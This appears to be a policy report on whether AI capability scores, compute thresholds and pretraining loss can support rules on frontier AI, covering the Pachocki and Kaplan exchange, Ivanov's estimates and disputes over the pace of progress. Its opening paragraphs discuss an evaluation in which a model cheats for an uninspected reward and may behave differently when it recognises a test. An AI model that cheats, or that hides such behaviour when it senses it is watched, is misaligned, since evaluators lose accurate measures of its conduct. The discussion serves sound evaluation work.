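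The tendency to cheat could still have quantitative structure despite this failure, because the model may have recognised some runs as tests. In those runs, the real chance of detection is close to 100%, whatever the instructions say, so the columns would not order the runs by the risk that the model responds to. Evaluators could check for this by making the same offer in a more ordinary setting, where the reward and the lack of inspection have an innocent explanation. If the reversal disappeared, the model's recognition of the test would be a likely cause.

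Recognition can also go unnoticed. If the model recognised half of the runs in every cell as tests and never cheated in those, every cheating rate would be half of what it would be in real work. The rates would keep their order, so the table would still pass, and the steps between incentives could still be sound.

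## Which rules on AI need capability to be a quantity

Laws and company policies that use a capability score depend on different properties of that score. Some only require that models can be ranked by capability, and would work even if capability had no equal steps. Others make no sense without equal steps, or without a true zero.

A hypothetical rule based on the ECI requires stricter safeguards for any model that scores above 170. If Epoch AI squared every score, a regulator could square the limit too, and the rule would cover exactly the same models. A second hypothetical rule, which forbids any new model to beat the best existing one by more than 5 points, needs an interval scale. It allows a step from 140 to 145 and a step from 165 to 170. After squaring, those steps are 1,425 and 1,675, so a limit of 1,500 would allow the first and forbid the second.

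The last rule forbids any model to be more than 1.5 times as capable as a reference model. This rule needs a ratio scale, because otherwise the limit depends on where the scale's zero is set. If the reference model scores 100 on Epoch AI's index, the limit is 150. But Epoch AI chose the zero of its index for convenience. If it took 50 points off every score, the reference model would score 50 and the limit would be 75, which is 125 on the old scale.

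Saying that capability grew "twice as fast" compares two differences, so it needs only an interval scale. Saying that a model is "twice as capable" needs a true zero, which conjoint measurement would not provide even if capability passed every test. A limit of twice the time horizon would be enforceable because hours can be compared as ratios, but it would limit the length of tasks rather than capability itself.

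The table sorts some rules and proposals by what they assume about capability. Two of the proposals come from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

| Rule or proposal | What someone has to compare | What it assumes about capability |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Californian law: extra duties above a set amount of training computation | An amount of computation with a limit | A rough order that follows computation |
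| OpenAI: stricter safeguards if a model could help a novice cause severe biological harm | One model with a description | A yes-or-no answer about one ability |
| Pachocki: no crossing a set level of prediction error until monitoring improves | A model's prediction error with a limit | An order that follows prediction error |
| Anthropic in 2024: a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute | Two amounts of computation | A rough order that follows computation |
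| Amodei: a wait before a much stronger model helps to build the next | The gap between two models | Equal steps, unless the rule defines "much stronger" in another way |
| Invented: a review whenever progress doubles its pace | Two rates of progress | Equal steps |
| Invented: no model more than twice as capable as today's best | Two levels of capability | Equal steps and a true zero |

### Thresholds on computation and on described abilities

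The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs.

Computation is a quantity whether or not capability is one. Lawmakers use it as a stand-in for capability because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model. This requires only that models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The EU's law allows exceptions in both directions, since a developer can contest the presumption that a model above the computation threshold is highly capable, and the European Commission can extend the rules to models below it.

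Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers in the EU, the United States and elsewhere largely assume that capability comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. AI companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Neither the EU's law nor California's counts the computation that a finished model uses to produce its answers.

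The tendency also changes over time. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply and carry over to training runs a million times larger, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 would be as capable as one trained with 4.4 × 10²⁶ operations using the methods and data of 2019. An old model above a fixed compute threshold could then be weaker than a new one below it. In that case, compute would rank the two models in the wrong order, and a capability scale with equal intervals would not fix that.

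In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a rule that such errors would affect less. Computation would determine only which models an outside tester must examine. The government could then block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. If computation were a poor stand-in for capability, some tests would be wasted and some models missed, but no model would be banned because of its computation alone.

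Some thresholds don't use a score. OpenAI treats a model as having "High" capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version of GPT-5 met this threshold, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Testers have to judge only one ability, which they could do even if there were no single ranking of models by general capability.

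### Limits on the size of a step

In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To apply this rule, someone has to decide which models are much stronger than their predecessors. If "much stronger" means a gain of ten points on an index, the rule treats a rise from 140 to 150 as the same increase in capability as a rise from 170 to 180.

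The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a new assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed. One definition of "notably more capable" was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. This definition measures the increase in computation and does not imply that every fourfold increase adds the same amount of capability.

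A regulator could instead name a series of marks in advance. In cybersecurity, these might be finding a flaw in a small program, turning a flaw into a working attack, and breaking into a defended network without help. Whenever a model passed a new mark, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days. A developer could then pass at most four to six marks a year, so the rule would limit pace even though it used only the order of the marks. People would still argue about where to put the marks, but nobody would have to show that the gaps between them were equal.

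Marks would also close a loophole. Under a limit of ten points per step, a developer could avoid the wait by gaining six points and then another six. With marks, the developer would still have to pass every one, however small its steps.

Limits on the pace of progress raise their own problems. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but this estimate depends on which models are in the graph and how one fits the lines. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph in several ways. One version, which also fits the data well, has a sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrive, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A rule that capped the new pace at 1.75 times the earlier one would be broken on METR's estimate but not on dprkay's. Both estimates assume that each point on the index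 is an equal step in capability, so agreement about which models to include would settle only part of the dispute.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that needs no benchmark questions. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Take a passage of N tokens, and let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

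loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N, and perplexity = e^loss.

Researchers also call this loss log-loss, cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2, its loss is 0.95 and its perplexity is 2.58. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.58 equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better, and perfect prediction gives a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

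The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019. For models from GPT-3.5 onwards, the test text is OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. The losses below come from Pachocki's essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other columns follow from these losses if the logarithms are natural, as is usual.

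| | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

Pachocki argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process: training a program to compress a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a program that predicts text well can store it in a shorter file. A model with a loss of 0.99 could in principle store 1,000 tokens in about 1,430 bits, and a model with a loss of 0.76 could store them in about 1,100. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained useful as a measure of progress while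 many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Loss is itself a quantity, since the bits saved on one passage add to the bits saved on another. But equal reductions in loss need not be equal steps in capability, just as equal increases in minutes on the time horizon need not be. Pachocki expects new abilities to arrive in a particular range of loss, but that wouldn't show whether equal reductions are equal steps, since the effects of a quantity need not be proportional to it.

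Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Because these limits are thresholds, they depend on whether loss puts models in the right order and do not need equal steps.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it (summarised in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究*, 2026). Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test.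 And a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

Kaplan supports the first point with OpenAI's models. oaoage gives the following losses and Anthropic internal index scores for four of them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

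GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. No conversion from loss to capability, even a nonlinear one, could give two models with equal losses different scores. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for the proposal because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Stretching or squeezing either scale can't change which model ranks higher on it, so the objection holds whether or not the index has equal steps. The objection does assume that the index is right to put o3 above GPT-4.5, but the 12-point gap is large compared with the roughly three points of uncertainty that Epoch AI gives for one model on the public index.

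Loss could also fail as an interval scale, with equal drops in loss corresponding to unequal gains in capability. Suppose three models received the same later training, had losses of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, and improved in that order, but the second improvement was three times the first on every reasonable measure. Loss would then be misleading about the pace of progress, but any threshold on it would still separate weaker models from stronger ones. Pachocki's limits could therefore still work, though the kind of failure Kaplan found is a bigger problem for them.

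Still, Kaplan's figures do not show that loss is a bad measure of pretraining. In the terms of conjoint measurement, a finished model's capability depends on two factors, its pretraining and what the developer does afterwards. Independence would hold if, of any two models given the same later training, the one with the lower loss was always more capable. Comparing o3 with GPT-4.5 can't test this, because they differ in pretraining and o3 also had much more reinforcement learning. If independence does hold, a cap on loss is a sensible limit on pretraining, and the open question is how much capability developers could add afterwards.

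### What a cap on loss would leave free

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast models with downloadable parameters improve at a fixed loss. He measured the loss of the pretrained models behind 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a formula that predicts the ECI score from that loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

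Ivanov stresses that the 52% estimate may not carry over, especially if a cap led companies to put all their effort into later training. The result was about the same whether he measured loss on code, web text or other data, which addresses the concern that recent models predict code better only because their training includes more of it. But he used only 19 models, and some narrower selections, such as the models of a single company, changed the estimate more. Even so, 52% stayed within the error bars of every alternative analysis.

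This result includes two claims that need different kinds of scale. The claim that newer models are better than older ones with the same loss only requires ranking the models, and it is enough to show that a cap on loss would not freeze capability. The "half as fast" claim requires equal steps on the ECI, whose intervals come partly from an assumed curve. Ivanov's formula also assumes that the effects of loss and date add, so a year of better methods adds 6.9 points whether the pretrained model is weak or strong. The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but as with the Rasch model, a good overall fit is a weak test of additivity. A developer could test additivity directly by applying several years' training methods to several pretrained models and checking the resulting table for double cancellation.

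### Whose loss?

A common limit also requires figures that are comparable across developers. The Rupture Brief notes that each company measures loss on its own code, so 0.70 at OpenAI and 0.70 at Anthropic are different achievements. According to oaoage, Kaplan considers the slopes comparable even though the levels are not, but the slopes are comparable only if the two scales have the same unit. Suppose half the tokens in one company's test are boilerplate that every model predicts perfectly, and the other half is as hard as its rival's whole test. Each model's loss would be half what it would be on the rival's test, and so would the company's yearly improvements. The ratio between its improvements in two years would be the same on either test, because halving every loss changes only the unit.

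Even within one company, a model's loss per token depends on how software splits text into tokens. If a passage has 1,000 tokens and a loss of 0.90 per token, and new software splits it into 900 tokens, equally good predictions give a loss of 1.00. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov adjusted his losses to remove this effect, and a regulator could require the same adjustment.

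Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in the test text, but it can be as capable as its developer likes. A company near a limit might find subtler ways to make its models predict the test text badly. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's post suggests placing outside evaluators inside companies and that regulatory scrutiny might deter this kind of gaming.

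These obstacles are serious for a shared limit, but less serious for a limit that each company sets against its own earlier models. Mowshowitz thinks how perplexity changes within one family of models matters most at first. In the same article, he quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around.

### The pace of progress on different scales

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the losses of its models. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Using perplexity instead of loss, which is its logarithm, would leave the factor at roughly six or seven, because the two are almost linearly related over such a short range.

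This claim is fairly robust for loss, but as a claim about capability it conflicts with the other measures. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration of 2024 at 90% on the ECI but 40% on METR's time horizon, and OpenAI's loss shows no acceleration that year. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models improved greatly.

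| Measure | Date of the acceleration | Later pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's internal index | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

A rule requiring a review whenever the pace of progress rose by half would have triggered one in 2024 if the pace was measured with the ECI, but not if it was measured with the time horizon or loss. In 2026, the rule would have triggered a review of OpenAI based on its loss. Whoever chose the scale would therefore have determined when the review took place.

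Only part of this disagreement is about the spacing of scales. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so it and the ECI measure partly different things. The measures also follow different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* finds that the ECI's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models and does not appear in Anthropic's, which sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. On this account, each company roughly doubled its pace once, and plotting only the best model at each date makes the two changes look like accelerations of the whole field.

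The sudden change in loss may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and released the accumulated improvements within a few months. If so, the line after February 2026 shows a company catching up, and extending it would overstate future progress. A limit on pace would have to specify the scale, the company, the period and the method of fitting the trend.

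### Drawing a line without equal steps

People have long used rough scales to make useful rules. In the early nineteenth century the naval officer Francis Beaufort graded winds from 0 to 12, and sailors came to judge the grade by how much sail a warship could carry. The steps are not equal in wind speed. By the usual conversion, a force 8 wind is about 2.8 times as fast as a force 4 wind and pushes about 8 times as hard. A captain who stays in harbour when forecasters expect force 8 or more does not need to know this, because the rule only requires grades that put winds in the right order and match what happens to ships.

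AI thresholds mostly aren't matched to observed effects, as wind forces are to what happens to ships. Sailors knew from experience what a force 8 gale does, but nobody has seen what a model with a loss of 0.69 will do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's chart. A regulator can tell from the order of losses that such a model would predict text better than any at 0.76, but has to test it to find out whether it could design a weapon.

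One cautious rule would require a review of any model more capable than the best one whose risks people have already examined. This rule only requires ranking models by capability. But it would apply to every tiny improvement, and companies would soon ask for a margin, such as five points on an index. A fixed margin assumes that a five-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the index. A regulator who wanted to weigh the cost of the reviews against the harm they prevent would also have to compare amounts of expected harm.

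Rules can avoid some of these difficulties by leaving general capability out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their computation. A rule might limit the share of computation that goes to experiments run by AI. That share is a quantity whether or not capability is, since half of a company's computation is twice a quarter of it. However, a very capable model could do more with a small share than a weaker one could with a large share.

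A government that needs a year to prepare would also like to know when models will cross a line. A forecast of that date may depend on the scale used, even though the date itself does not. Suppose the best model's time horizon rises from 1 hour to 4 and then to 16 over two years, as in the example that compared it with the ECI, and the line is at 100 hours. If the horizon keeps quadrupling each year, models will cross the line in about 16 months. If it keeps growing by 12 hours a year, as it did in the second year, they will take seven years. Both forecasts assume steady growth, one on a logarithmic scale and the other on a scale of hours. Here the past data favour the logarithmic scale, since growth in hours was not steady, but with noisier data the choice would be harder. Testing every new model before release removes the need for a forecast, but it means testing many models that turn out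 to be nowhere near the line.
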